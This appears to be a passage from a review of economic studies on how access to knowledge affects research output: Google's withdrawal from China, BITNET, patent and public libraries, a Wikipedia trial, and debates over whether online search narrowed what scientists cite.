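### Economists in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan

Hussinger and Palladini study academic economists, who need little equipment and publish almost entirely in journals. If economists find it harder to get information, the effect should show up in their papers. The study follows 1,141 economists who worked only at universities in mainland China and 1,004 at universities in Hong Kong or Taiwan, from 2007 to 2017. A paper with two authors counts as half a paper for each.

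The model is

expected output = exp(β · Treat · Post + author effect + year effect)

where Treat is 1 for an economist in mainland China and 0 otherwise, and Post is 1 from 2011 onwards. The author effect captures lasting differences between people, such as talent, and the year effect captures changes common to both groups. For weighted publications, β is −0.33. Since exp(−0.33) is about 0.72, economists in mainland China published 28% less than the model would predict from the other group's experience. They received 30% fewer weighted citations.

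In absolute terms, the change is small. The mainland economists averaged 0.26 weighted papers a year before Google's withdrawal, or roughly one solo paper every four years. The estimated loss is about 0.08 weighted papers a year.

Economists with foreign co-authors lost less, with 20% fewer weighted publications and 22% fewer citations. Hussinger and Palladini take this as evidence that lost access to information explains the decline, because a colleague abroad can pass on what Google no longer finds. About two-thirds of the mainland group had such co-authors, so the remaining third must have lost much more, perhaps around 45%. But they count foreign co-authors over the whole period, including the years after the withdrawal. An economist whose output held up for some other reason had more chances to write with a foreigner, so the causation could partly run the other way.

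### How quickly the fall came

If search engines affect research by changing what people read, a loss of access should take time to reach the journals. Economics has slow peer review, yet output fell in the first year. Converted into percentages, the differences between the mainland and comparison groups, relative to the difference in 2010, are:

| Year | Weighted publications | Weighted citations |
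|---|---|---|
| 2007 | +11% | −11% |
| 2008 | −1% | −1% |
| 2009 | −4% | −4% |
| 2011 | −27% | −35% |
| 2012 | −34% | −35% |
| 2013 | −25% | −32% |
| 2014 | −41% | −39% |
| 2015 | −18% | −37% |
| 2016 | −28% | −7% |
| 2017 | −14% | −11% |

None of the differences before 2010 is statistically significant, which supports the parallel-trends assumption. The differences in publications in 2017 and in citations in 2016 and 2017 are also not significant, so the gap had largely closed by then.

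Hussinger and Palladini respond to the timing problem with evidence on peer review. Across all economics journals, one study found that papers took an average of 25 weeks to go from submission to acceptance, and another found 18 months. Papers go through about two rounds of review. Later comments tend to concern a paper's wider implications, and answering them takes new reading. A paper nearly finished in mid-2010 could therefore stall when its author lost access to Google. On this account, much of the early fall came from delays in revising papers.

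If papers were only delayed, there should be a catch-up when they come out. In the table, the mainland economists did not do better than the comparison group in any year after 2010, so delay alone cannot explain the fall. If Google was still usable with some patience at the end of July 2010, a fall of 27% in 2011 is also large for such a minor inconvenience.

The later years are also hard to explain if Google was the whole cause. The gap narrowed after the complete block in June 2014, though 2015 to 2017 should have been the worst years if search mattered so much. Perhaps economists had found other ways to get information by then. In a 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua University, which Hussinger and Palladini cite, 26% said they could regularly get around the Great Firewall with a virtual private network (software that hides which sites a user visits), though none of the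 usual methods worked well. Or something other than Google may have caused much of the fall in 2011.

### Who is in the sample

Hussinger and Palladini kept only economists with at least one publication before 2010 and one after it. They wanted to compare the same people before and after Google's withdrawal, and to exclude anyone who had joined or left Chinese academia because of it. This rule removed 39,508 authors, and the final sample has only 2,145. The estimate therefore describes established economists and cannot show what happened to the field's total output. If some economists stopped publishing after 2010 because they lost Google, the true loss is larger than the estimate, since the sample excludes them.

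The same rule could also make output appear to fall when it hadn't. An author enters the data in the year of her first paper, so everyone's first year contains a publication, while later years without a paper count as zero. If an economist first publishes in 2009 and then publishes once every three years, her output appears to fall from one paper a year to a third of a paper. No one in the sample has a first year after 2010, so average output drops at about the time of the withdrawal in any group with many newcomers. The mainland group had more newcomers, as its members were in the data for an average of 2.4 of the four years up to 2010, compared with 3.1 for the others. The check on earlier trends would not reveal this, because new authors kept entering the data in each of those earlier years.

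Hussinger and Palladini run several tests that bear on the problem. Weighted publications still fall by about 31% when they adjust for career length and funding, and also when they match each mainland economist to someone with a similar record in 2010. But their career adjustment is a smooth curve, which cannot follow a one-year spike, and they note that the high output of authors' first years distorts it. Another method, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the comparison group so that its earlier path resembles the mainland group's. It gives a loss of 0.037 weighted papers a year, or about 14% of the earlier average. The estimated effect is negative under all these methods, but 28% looks to be in the upper part of the plausible range.

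The data also cover only journals in English, so an economist who switched to Chinese journals after losing Google would appear to publish less even if she wrote as much as before. Hussinger and Palladini know of no major policy change during the period that would have affected publications. The rule that Chinese scholars must publish at least a third of their research in Chinese journals did not come until 2020. This removes one reason for a switch, but Hussinger and Palladini also expect economists without Google to rely more on local information, which would be another reason to switch.

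They also dropped 1,249 economists who moved between countries and more than 2,300 with affiliations both in China and elsewhere, because they could not tell where those people worked. They acknowledge that this may tilt the sample toward less successful scholars. (Economists with a second affiliation abroad showed no significant effect.)

### The most successful economists

The quarter of economists with the most citations per paper in 2010 had the largest declines, with weighted publications down 39.5% and citations down 37.5%. In the bottom quarter, publications fell by 20% and citations did not change significantly. Hussinger and Palladini worry that China's best economists were losing touch with the research frontier. They also found that references to papers less than three years old became rarer in both the mainland and comparison groups after Google's withdrawal, but fell more in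 the mainland group. This is some of the study's better evidence that economists were finding less new work, and a problem with newcomers to the data would not obviously produce it.

Yet economists who had published in the field's top journals before 2010 showed no effect. Hussinger and Palladini think this supports their account of the timing, because top journals take much longer to review papers, so a rapid fall would appear only in other journals. But the data run to 2017, long enough for a delayed effect to appear. The economists who had published in top journals all had foreign co-authors, which may have protected them.

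A simpler explanation is that the test, with only about 300 observations, could not detect much. The estimate for the most-cited quarter uses 3,439 observations and has a standard error of 0.13. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so 300 observations would give a standard error of roughly 0.43. A fall of 28%, which is 0.33 on the same scale, would be smaller than that and hard to distinguish from chance. The result neither contradicts the loss among highly cited economists nor supports the explanation about slow review.

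Two further comparisons weaken the argument. Economists at China's elite universities, who might have had officially approved access to Google, lost as much as other economists. Economists in provinces with additional web filters also lost as much as those in provinces without them, whereas Kong and colleagues found that local filters made things worse for firms. Hussinger and Palladini suggest the filters made no difference to economists because only a minority of scientists tried to get around the Great Firewall.

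### Search, foreign content or other services?

After Google became unavailable, people in China could still open scientific websites and databases directly, as Zheng and Wang point out. An economist who knew which journal she wanted could go to its site, but it became harder for her to find foreign work she did not already know about, a task that search engines make easier.

Losses were greatest among firms in industries that depend on foreign technology, and Baidu remained a reasonable way to find Chinese pages. The studies are therefore mainly evidence of a search engine's value for reaching knowledge in another language and another country. They are weaker evidence of what an American scientist would lose if Google closed and Bing, which covers much of the same material, stayed open.

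If a loss began in 2010, search is the most likely cause among Google's products, because its other services were largely unchanged that year. YouTube, Google Docs and Blogger were already unavailable before the withdrawal, and Google Maps, Music and Shopping remained available until 2012 or later. In 2014 users lost Gmail and Google's translation tool along with search. An inventor who could no longer quickly translate a Japanese patent or easily write to a colleague abroad might also stay closer to familiar technology. Zheng and Wang describe their result as the effect of Google and its affiliated services together, and their design cannot separate the effect of search from that of the other services.

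### What a loss shows about a gain

Losing a tool can hurt more in the short run than never having had it. Someone who has organised her work around Google has dropped other habits, such as browsing printed journals or asking a librarian, and needs time to rebuild them. Hussinger and Palladini expect losses to appear at once and then fade, and gains to build slowly as people learn to use the tools they have. Their results for economists fit the pattern they expect for losses. But Kong and colleagues describe a persistent fall for firms, which might have found foreign knowledge harder to replace.

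Even if the Chinese estimate of a 28% loss in output were exactly right, it would not follow that giving people Google raises their output by 28%. An economist whose output falls from 100 to 72 has lost 28%, but would need a 39% gain to return to 100.

The studies also measure how one group did relative to another, and the other group may gain some of what the first loses. A journal that publishes sixty papers a year will still publish sixty if economists in China send it fewer good ones, because economists elsewhere will fill the places. The world then loses only the difference in quality between the missing papers and their replacements.

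Hoberg, Li and Phillips similarly found, in *Internet Access and US-China Innovation Competition*, that Chinese firms patented more as internet use spread and they became better able to gather knowledge online. The firms' new patents cited those of American competitors at a high rate, and those competitors then cut their research spending and filed fewer patents. Looking only at Chinese firms would therefore overstate the benefit to innovation as a whole.

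## Do other gains in access to knowledge raise output?

Google's withdrawal from China made foreign research harder to find, but most of it stayed available to anyone who knew where to look. Some other changes in access brought documents closer to people who had needed to travel to read them, and one made it easier for researchers at different universities to exchange messages and data. Comparing these cases helps to show whether output depends on finding knowledge, on being able to get it easily, or on something else that changes at the same time.

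| Case | Documents | Help with finding them | Contact with other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's withdrawal from China | Mostly unchanged | Worse | Little change until 2014 |
| BITNET, a network for universities, from 1981 | Some shared files | Little change | Much easier |
| Patent libraries, 1975–1997 | Full patents nearby | Indexes and trained staff | A possible meeting place |
| Carnegie public libraries, 1883–1919 | Books nearby | Shelves and staff | A possible meeting place |
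| Wikipedia trial, 2015 | Short summaries | References to key papers | No change |

### Email between universities

BITNET began in May 1981 as a link between the City University of New York and Yale. It offered email, mailing lists and file transfer, but the web did not exist yet. A scientist could get a data set from a colleague at another university, but first had to know which colleague had it.

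Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008), in *Restructuring Research*, studied 270 American universities that published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For each of the 36,315 possible pairs of universities, they recorded whether the two published a joint paper in a given year. Pairs in which both universities had joined BITNET, an early computer network for universities, published together in 0.315% of years, compared with 0.072% for all other pairs. That fourfold gap mostly reflects which universities joined and when. After adjusting for lasting differences between pairs, the year and each university's research resources, they estimate that joining raised the yearly chance of a joint paper by 0.067 percentage points, or about 40%. By 1990, 225 universities had joined, forming 25,200 connected pairs, so the estimate implies about 17 more collaborating pairs a year.

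Collaboration did not rise before the two universities joined, or when only one had joined. Both results count against the idea that ambitious universities were simply buying computers and seeking partners at the same time.

Middle-ranking universities gained most. Agrawal and Goldfarb split the universities into three equal groups by their earlier funding from the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. Joint papers between the top and middle groups rose by 133%. The rise was largest between neighbours, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Total publications rose in the middle group but not in the other two. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let universities divide the work, with a top university running the expensive equipment and sending data to a partner for analysis.

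In a sample of 163 collaborations, many of the partners had previously worked at the same university, mostly as professor and student. Email helped these partners work together, but they did not need it to find each other.

The seven journals did not publish more papers over the period, so Agrawal and Goldfarb say that they cannot tell whether total productivity rose.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2010) avoids the problem of a fixed set of journals by following the careers of 3,114 life scientists at 314 American institutions over 25 years. Scientists published more and worked with more new co-authors once their campus had BITNET, and the gains were larger for women and for scientists outside elite institutions. In a 2009 version with a larger sample, Ding and colleagues also found gains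 for early- and mid-career scientists, but none for older ones.

People with fewer colleagues and resources nearby gained the most, as the wider-reach argument predicts, though they mainly reached other people. Rising collaboration can also inflate paper counts per scientist. If two scientists who each wrote two papers a year alone write the same four papers together, each is credited with four papers, but the total is still four.

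Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after their university joined BITNET. New teams of inventors account for the increase. A network can therefore raise output by bringing people together, even if nobody finds more literature. Studies of "the Internet" that do not separate email from search engines may credit one with the effects of the other.

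### Patents within driving distance

American patents are public, but before the Internet most people could not easily read them. Washington had the full collection, and by 1975 twenty libraries elsewhere had copies, mostly in the Midwest and on the East Coast. Inventors in other places had to travel or pay a patent agent. The Patent Office then began adding libraries, and by 1997 every state had at least one. Each library had to have 20 years of patents, free search tools and staff trained in patent searches.

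Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compare the areas within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 libraries that held other government documents. Over the five years after a patent library opened, inventors nearby filed 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 people than expected from the comparison areas, a rise of 18%. With other comparison groups, the rise is between 8% and 20%. The main estimate has a standard error of 1.5 patents, so the data are consistent with a true effect of about 1% to 35%. The extra patents received about as many citations as other patents, so they do not seem to be of lower quality.

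Libraries applied for patent status, and the order of openings makes it look unlikely that they applied early because their cities expected a boom in invention. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got patent libraries before San Francisco did, and some librarians told Furman and colleagues that they had applied partly because of the annual training trip to Washington. When Furman and colleagues limited the comparison group to areas that would get a patent library later, the rise was 13%.

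Library staff could help people search but not prepare applications, and the number of local patent attorneys did not change. This makes it less likely that the libraries just made patents easier to file without making anyone more inventive.

The wording of the new patents suggests that people were reading and using what the libraries held. Furman and colleagues looked for words that had appeared in American patents before, but never in patents from the area around the library. Of every 3.4 extra patents, 1.9 contained such a word, and another 0.8 contained a word that had first reached the area after the library opened. Patents with words new to all American patents did not increase. The libraries spread existing ideas to new places, but this test shows no increase in ideas that nobody had had before. (It could miss some, because a new combination of familiar parts may need no new words.)

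The gain was largest in chemistry. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours on average in chemistry and 3 hours in electrical engineering, probably because a chemical patent shows the exact molecule. Furman and colleagues also describe how one such patent led the drug company Pfizer to the antibiotic Zithromax. By 1980, Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better antibiotic and was close to giving up. At the Patent Office, its chemists came across a Yugoslav company's patent on a molecule with the properties they wanted. They modified the molecule slightly, and Pfizer applied for its own patent within six months of the Yugoslav one's publication. Zithromax reached annual sales of $2 billion.

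The patent libraries increased output by 22% among inventors and teams that had patented before, and by 25% among new teams. If people had benefited mostly from meeting each other at the library, established teams should have gained little. So unlike BITNET, the libraries did not work mainly by creating new teams.

Like a search engine, a patent library makes searching easier and brings in ideas from elsewhere. But it also supplies the documents themselves, and the study cannot separate the value of having patents nearby from the value of indexes and trained staff. A printed index does not rank a patent higher because other people have read it. The libraries therefore show what wider access to ideas can do without popularity feedback, and a search engine that ranks by citations might do less well.

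### Public libraries and cheaper books

Ordinary public libraries offered even less help with finding particular technical knowledge, but they seem to have raised patenting too. Between 1883 and 1919, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 of them across the United States. *Knowledge Access* (Berkes and Nencka, 2020) compares towns that built a Carnegie library with towns that applied and qualified for a grant but never built a library. Patenting rose by 7% to 11% in the towns with libraries over the next 20 years.

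In the 2019 version of their paper, Berkes and Nencka describe comparison towns that had preliminary approval for a Carnegie library and then turned it down. These towns are a better comparison than towns that never applied, but they may differ from towns that accepted, for example in how much they were willing to spend on public services. Some of the gain could also have come from people meeting at the library.

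Price, like distance, can limit access to knowledge. Thompson and Hanley cite work by Biasi and Moser on a copyright change during the Second World War that made German science books more accessible to American researchers. American scientists then produced more articles, books, patents and doctorates in the fields those books covered. Many of them presumably knew about the books already, so the gain seems to have come from access to the books rather than from learning that they existed.

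### Patents on the web

Online tools such as Google Patents now give people the access to patents that patent libraries did, with full-text search and no need to travel. In the 2018 version of their study, Furman and colleagues found that the advantage of living near a patent library disappeared after the Internet arrived. Online access probably replaced the libraries, which fits the view that the advantage came from reading patents.

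Once inventors everywhere could read patents online, a nearby library no longer gave anyone an advantage. This is thin causal evidence on patent search tools, because the gap between areas would have closed in the same way whether online access raised patenting across the country by 20% or not at all. To measure the effect of a tool like Google Patents, a study would need some inventors to get it later than others for reasons unrelated to their work, which doesn't happen when a website opens to everyone on the same day.

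### Adding chemistry to Wikipedia

Thompson and Hanley (2017) ran a randomised trial in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*. They paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover, then uploaded a random half in January 2015 and kept the rest as a control group. They checked whether papers in 50 leading chemistry journals came to resemble the uploaded articles more than the unpublished ones.

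The study scored the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100 by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. The average score between a Wikipedia article and a journal paper was 1.48. Papers from three to nine months after the upload date were 0.026 points less similar to the articles that were not uploaded than papers from the six months before it, because the subjects and vocabulary of chemistry shift over time. Relative to that decline, similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.033 points, about 2% of the average score.

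Thompson and Hanley estimate that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 papers. They assume that the effect falls on the most similar 4% of papers, which gives 41 Elsevier papers per article, and then scale up from Elsevier's 16% market share. The estimate is rough, and "influenced" may mean that only a few words changed.

Because the lottery assigned topics rather than people, the trial can detect changes in papers by chemists who never saw the articles but learned from colleagues who had.

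The effect was clearest in the introductions of papers and only about half as large in the methods sections. Chemists may have used Wikipedia more to explain how their work fitted into the field than to design experiments, though nine months may be too short for a new method to reach print. The trial did not measure how many papers chemists wrote. Thompson and Hanley found no difference in citations between papers close to the uploaded articles and papers close to the unpublished ones. The trial shows that accessible summaries change what scientists write, but gives no evidence that they raise the volume or quality of research.

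Like a search engine, a Wikipedia article directs readers to a few papers out of thousands. Each article in the trial cited two or three academic works on average, so the lottery also determined which works Wikipedia would cite. By one statistical method, works cited in the uploaded articles received 91% more citations than works cited in the unpublished ones. By a second method, which gives less weight to a few heavily cited papers, the gain was about 24% and could easily have been chance. With only 107 cited works, the size of this effect is very uncertain. Unlike a search engine, a Wikipedia article also summarises the research, so some authors may have cited papers they had never opened.

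An older natural experiment supports the idea that attention alone can raise citations. During a 1978 strike at the *New York Times*, its journalists still wrote about new studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the newspaper did not publish the articles. Doctors could still read the journal itself. Phillips and colleagues, cited by Thompson and Hanley, found that coverage in the newspaper raised a study's citations in the first year by 73%.

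Finding a paper may help little if the reader can't access it. An early summary of the trial, *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), reported a stronger effect in developing countries, where scientists have less access to journals. The later analysis found the reverse. Similarity rose by 0.062 points for papers from the richest fifth of countries but did not rise for papers from the poorest two-fifths. Thompson and Hanley think the most likely reason is that people in poor countries use Wikipedia less. They also suggest that readers may need access to the journals to benefit fully from a Wikipedia article that cites them. If so, search engines and open access to papers would help more together than either would alone.

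## Did online search narrow what scientists read and cite?

From the mid-1990s, publishers put most scientific journals online within about ten years, and many scientists began searching for articles instead of leafing through printed issues. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans reported that the move online had led scientists to cite newer work and a smaller range of articles and journals. Other researchers, some using the same citation database, found that scientists were citing older work and spreading their citations more widely.

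### Evans's evidence

Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, combined citation records from 1945 to 2005 for about 6,000 of the most cited journals with records of which journals were online from 1998 to 2005, how many years of issues they offered, and whether readers had to pay. The data cover 34 million articles. Evans compared each journal and each subfield with itself as more of its issues went online, so lasting differences between journals or subfields do not affect the results. He also adjusted for a steady trend over time, the length of articles and reference lists, and the age of the words in titles, because a paper on a new subject has little old work to cite.

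He measured citation concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each article's share of the citations. The index is 0.25 (4 × 0.25²) if four articles share a journal's citations equally, and 1 if one article gets them all.

His models predict these changes for an average journal or subfield when more years of issues go online, both free and through paid archives:

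| Outcome | Extra years online | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of cited work | 15 | 5.6 years | under 4.5 years |
| Distinct articles cited, per journal | 5 | 600 | 200 |
| Distinct articles cited, per subfield | 5 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Distinct journals cited, per subfield | 5 | 19 | 16 |
| Herfindahl index, per journal | 10 (paid only) | 0.088 | 0.105 |

A journal has an index of 0.088 if about eleven articles share its citations equally. At 0.105 the number is between nine and ten.

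The fall from 600 articles to 200 is relative to what would have happened if the journal had stayed in print only. The number of distinct articles that scientists cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005, because the literature was growing. Evans claims that it would have risen faster if the journals had not gone online.

Evans thinks the cause is the switch from browsing to searching. A reader looking for one article in a printed volume passes others on the way, some of which turn out to matter. Print indexes listed little more than titles and authors, so readers had to skim many marginal articles, and Evans suggests that this poor indexing was one of the print library's main strengths. An online search leads straight to the relevant articles, and their links lead to widely cited work. Scientists then agree sooner on what matters, and they may forget a finding that doesn't catch on quickly.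 This explanation combines two of the mechanisms above, fewer chance meetings and popularity feedback.

Evans's data cannot confirm the explanation, because they record when a journal went online, not how anyone found its articles. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, argued that citations were changing because of the tools that came with online access, such as links to related articles and ranking by times cited, and not because of the access itself. Bill Hooker, whose analysis appears in Open Access News' *Online researchers have access to more articles but cite fewer* (2008), suggested a cause unrelated to search. Journal prices were rising and libraries were cancelling subscriptions, which would concentrate reading on the journals that every library felt it had to keep. Evans found that paid access raised the concentration of citations within journals and free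 access slightly lowered it, as one would expect if Hooker were right. But each extra year of free issues also went with 14% fewer distinct articles cited, which rising prices do not explain.

### Trends in the whole literature

The first detailed reply, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault's *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008), covered science as a whole. It counted the citations that 27 million papers received within two and five years of publication. Early in the twentieth century, only 10% to 20% of papers received any. By 2005, 80% of medical papers were cited at least once within two years, as were 60% of papers in the natural sciences and engineering and 55% in the social sciences.

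Citations also became more evenly spread across papers. In 1990, the most cited 24% of medical papers received 80% of the citations, and by 2005 the most cited 33% did. The share of papers that received 80% of citations rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. The humanities showed no trend, perhaps because scholars there cite more books than articles.

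In medicine and the natural sciences, the concentration of citations rose from the 1960s and began to fall around 1990. Journals started to go online about five years later, so something else must have started the decline.

The same three researchers disputed Evans's finding on the age of references in a letter to *Science* in January 2009, which Open Access News reprinted in part. The median age of references in science and engineering rose from 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004, mostly after the mid-1960s. In nuclear physics and astrophysics, which had online access earliest, references became more recent for some years in the 1990s, then older again from 2000. Gingras and colleagues concluded that Evans had observed a temporary trend.

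Surveys of reading also contradict Evans's results. Carol Tenopir and Donald King had studied scholars' reading habits since 1977, and Tenopir told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that they had found "exactly the opposite." The number of older articles that researchers read had held steady for twenty years, then risen over the next ten. The number of journals they read from had also risen in those ten years. She expected citations to show the same change a few years later.

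Evans could still be right despite these trends. For example, if the number of distinct papers cited in a field rose from 10,000 in 1998 to 13,000 in 2005, it might have reached 15,000 without online access. Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of online availability, but they argue that any narrowing must be marginal or an artefact, because most journals had gone online and citations had still spread out.

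The size of Evans's estimate strengthens their argument. If five more years online cut the number of cited articles to a third, other forces would have to triple that number to keep it level. The expected fall is smaller than two-thirds because not every journal had gained five years of both free and paid access by 2005, but an effect anywhere near this size should have visibly lowered the overall trend. A small narrowing effect could easily go undetected in these data.

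### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a field has ten papers, four with five citations each and six with none. Later, four of the uncited papers receive one citation each, and nothing else changes. The Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes, is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has them all.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
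| Share of papers with a citation | 40% | 80% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Gini coefficient, all ten papers | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Gini coefficient, cited papers only | 0 | 0.33 |

Scientists now cite twice as many papers, and no paper has lost a citation. Three measures show citations spreading out, but the fourth shows them becoming more unequal because the newly cited papers are among the least cited.

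Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found the same reversal in real data. They followed a constant set of journals from 1980 to 2020 and calculated the Gini coefficient in two ways. The citation-based method counts the citations that one year's papers later receive. The reference-based method looks at the earlier work that one year's papers cite. The ranges below cover different time windows.

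| Change in the Gini coefficient, 1980–2020 | Uncited papers included | Uncited papers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Citation-based | Fell 5% to 8% | Fell 0% to 2.5% |
| Reference-based | Fell 5% to 8% | Rose 4% to 7% |

Researchers who start from reference lists miss papers that nobody cited unless they deliberately add them. Among all papers in the database, the share without a citation after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. Leaving out uncited papers therefore hides the main change, which Kozlowski and colleagues attribute to the growing weight of Asia and Europe in science, not to search tools.

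Citations became less concentrated mainly between 1990 and about 2005 or 2010. Before and after that period, concentration was flat or rising, depending on the method. The decline therefore ended within a few years of Google Scholar's launch in late 2004. This timing proves little about Google Scholar's effect, but it fits poorly with the claim that the tool spread citations more widely.

The Herfindahl index, which both sides used, falls whenever the number of papers rises, even if the pattern of citations stays the same. It is 0.01 for a hundred equally cited papers and 0.005 for two hundred. Larivière and colleagues say that its long decline simply reflects the growth in papers, so it is the weakest of their three measures.

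Results also depend on whether researchers count citations by article or by author. Nielsen and Andersen, cited by Kozlowski and colleagues, found that the most cited authors receive a growing share of all citations. This can happen even as citations spread across more articles, because prolific authors put their names on more papers.

### Are fewer references better references?

Stevan Harnad, an advocate of free online access to research, accepted that citations might be narrowing but disagreed about what it meant. *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?* (Harnad, 2008) argues that scientists in the print era cited what their libraries could afford, which was not always the best work. Some may have cited papers after seeing only the title and abstract. Once they could open everything, they could cite only the most relevant papers.

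Harnad's evidence came from astrophysics, where practically all papers were free online. Michael Kurtz had found that reference lists in the field became slightly shorter as access became complete. Harnad accepted that some scientists also follow the crowd, but he considered better selection the more likely explanation. He also thought online searches could turn up as many lucky finds as a printed issue. In most other fields, only about 15% of papers were free online, so he thought it was too early to test either explanation there. He warned against pooling fields because physicists cite new work within months, while scholars in other fields take years.

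Better selection could explain shorter reference lists in astrophysics, but so could everyone reading the same well-known papers. Telling the two apart would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on citations, and Harnad does not offer one.

### Following journals as they went online

Overall trends cannot isolate the effect of putting an article online. For *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, McCabe and Snyder (2015) traced by hand when each yearly volume of 100 economics and business journals went online and through which service, then counted the citations to each volume from 1980 to 2005. Evans's source for online dates left out JSTOR, a digital archive of old journal issues that McCabe and Snyder consider the most important platform for economists.

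McCabe and Snyder found no clear evidence that putting a journal volume online typically increased its citations. In a simple comparison, online volumes typically had almost 300% more citations, about as large a lead as earlier studies had found, but better journals were more likely to be online. Comparing each volume with itself over time reduced the typical increase to 5%. Also accounting for how citations change as a volume ages reduced it to 1%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

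The adjustment for age matters for Evans's results. Citations to an average volume peak in the fifth year after publication, at about three times their starting level, and then slowly decline. When a volume goes online, its citations are usually still rising if it is recent and falling if it is old, so without the adjustment, online access appears to help new work and harm old work. McCabe and Snyder found this pattern when they used the method of a 2009 follow-up by Evans and Reimer, with a boost of 33% for the newest volumes and losses of up to 19% for older ones. Both effects nearly disappeared when they adjusted for age and time. Evans's 2008 models assumed one common time trend for all journals, so his finding that citations became more recent could have the same cause.

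Online access had no effect on citations on average, but JSTOR was an exception. Each doubling in the number of subscribing institutions raised citations to JSTOR articles by about 10%, and by as much as 17% for articles from 1956 to 1965, which were often hard to get on paper. Elsevier's platform, ScienceDirect, had no measurable effect on citations to its older volumes.

McCabe and Snyder found no sign that JSTOR narrowed citations. It increased citations to both popular and obscure articles, and it raised the share of pre-1986 articles cited at least once in a given year. For volumes from 1956 to 1965, doubling subscriptions raised that share by about 18%, which would take it from 20% to about 24%. The share did not change for the newest volumes.

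The gains were also larger where access had been poor, as the wider-reach argument implies. The effect on authors outside the West was more than double the effect on Americans. But within the United States, authors at lower-ranked institutions gained no more than those at the top 100.

Economics and business are an imperfect test of Evans's claim, because he found less narrowing in business scholarship than in the life sciences. McCabe and Snyder ran a similar analysis on 100 biology journals and 100 history journals, and the JSTOR results were much the same. Their evidence on the effect of putting articles online is better than Evans's, but it ends in 2005 and, like his, does not record who used a search engine.

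### Google Scholar and older papers

Google Scholar's ranking favours highly cited papers, and papers need time to collect citations, so the ranking should also favour older work. Many earlier databases listed the newest articles first. Whether search leads scientists to cite older or newer papers may therefore depend on how the engine sorts its results, which would help explain why citation patterns in the period Evans studied look different from those in later periods.

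*On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014), a study by Google staff, found that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. The share rose in 231 of 261 subject categories. It grew by 56% in business and economics but hardly changed in engineering and chemistry. Two-thirds of the overall increase came after 2001, when publishers were digitising their archives and full-text search was spreading. The number of articles published each year almost tripled over the whole period, which the Google team expected to shift citations towards newer work. They concluded that easier searching and reading had a larger effect.

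They also cite an analysis by Huntington and colleagues of web logs from a group of Ohio libraries, which found that readers who came to an article from a search service were far more likely to open older articles than readers who were browsing. This is closer to direct evidence than a trend in citations, and it goes against Evans's view that searching steers people away from older literature. But people may search when they want older work and browse when they want to keep up with new research.

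The main objection to crediting Google Scholar is that references had been growing older since the mid-1960s, long before it launched. In Verstak and colleagues' data, the trend sped up around 2000, which was also several years before the launch. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Growing Impact of Older Articles* (2014) concluded that digital publishing and better search could explain only part of the trend. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that a young field has little old literature to cite, so its references grow older whatever tools people use. That might help explain the 39% rise in the share of older citations in computer science, but it is a poor explanation for the 30% rise in medicine, a much older field.

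The growth of the literature also affects the age of the papers scientists cite. If the number of papers grows at a constant rate and scientists' habits stay the same, the mix of old and new references stays the same. If growth slows, references become older. Larivière and colleagues found that this happened during both World Wars, when scientists published fewer papers.

*Back to the past* (2016) puts some of the responsibility on Google Scholar, on the grounds that users rarely look beyond the first page of results and the first page favours highly cited papers. Experiments that change the order of a list can test this hypothesis better than citation trends can.

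### Google Scholar and lesser-known journals

In a companion study, *Rise of the Rest*, Acharya, Verstak and colleagues (2014) looked at journals outside the ten most cited in each subject. These journals' share of all citations rose from 27% in 1995 to 47% in 2013. In a typical subject, they published 245 of the year's 1,000 most cited papers in 2013, up from 149 in 1995. If search engines sent everyone to the most prestigious journals, these shares should have fallen.

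Part of the rise probably comes from how the study counts journals. Ten journals are a fifth of a field with fifty journals but a tenth of a field with a hundred, so as journals multiply, the top ten's share of highly cited papers would fall even if readers behaved as before. The study also covers only journals that published at least 100 articles from 2009 to 2013, so it leaves out those that had closed by then. Most of these were probably minor, so leaving them out makes the share of lesser journals in 1995 look too small. Acharya and colleagues cite work by Larivière, Lozano and Gingras showing that the traditional top journals had been publishing a shrinking share of highly cited papers since about 1990. Here too, Google Scholar could have added to the trend but cannot have started it.

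### A comparison around the launch

A stronger test needs papers that gained more from Google Scholar than others did. Drivas (2024), in *The role of online search platforms in scientific diffusion*, matched papers from the 1950s and 1960s, which had been harder to find, with papers from the 1980s that had similar citation patterns before 2004, and compared the two groups after Google Scholar's launch. In a summary on the LSE Impact Blog (2025), he explains that the matching was meant to separate the tool's effect from the effects of the growing volume of papers and of other events that change how people cite.

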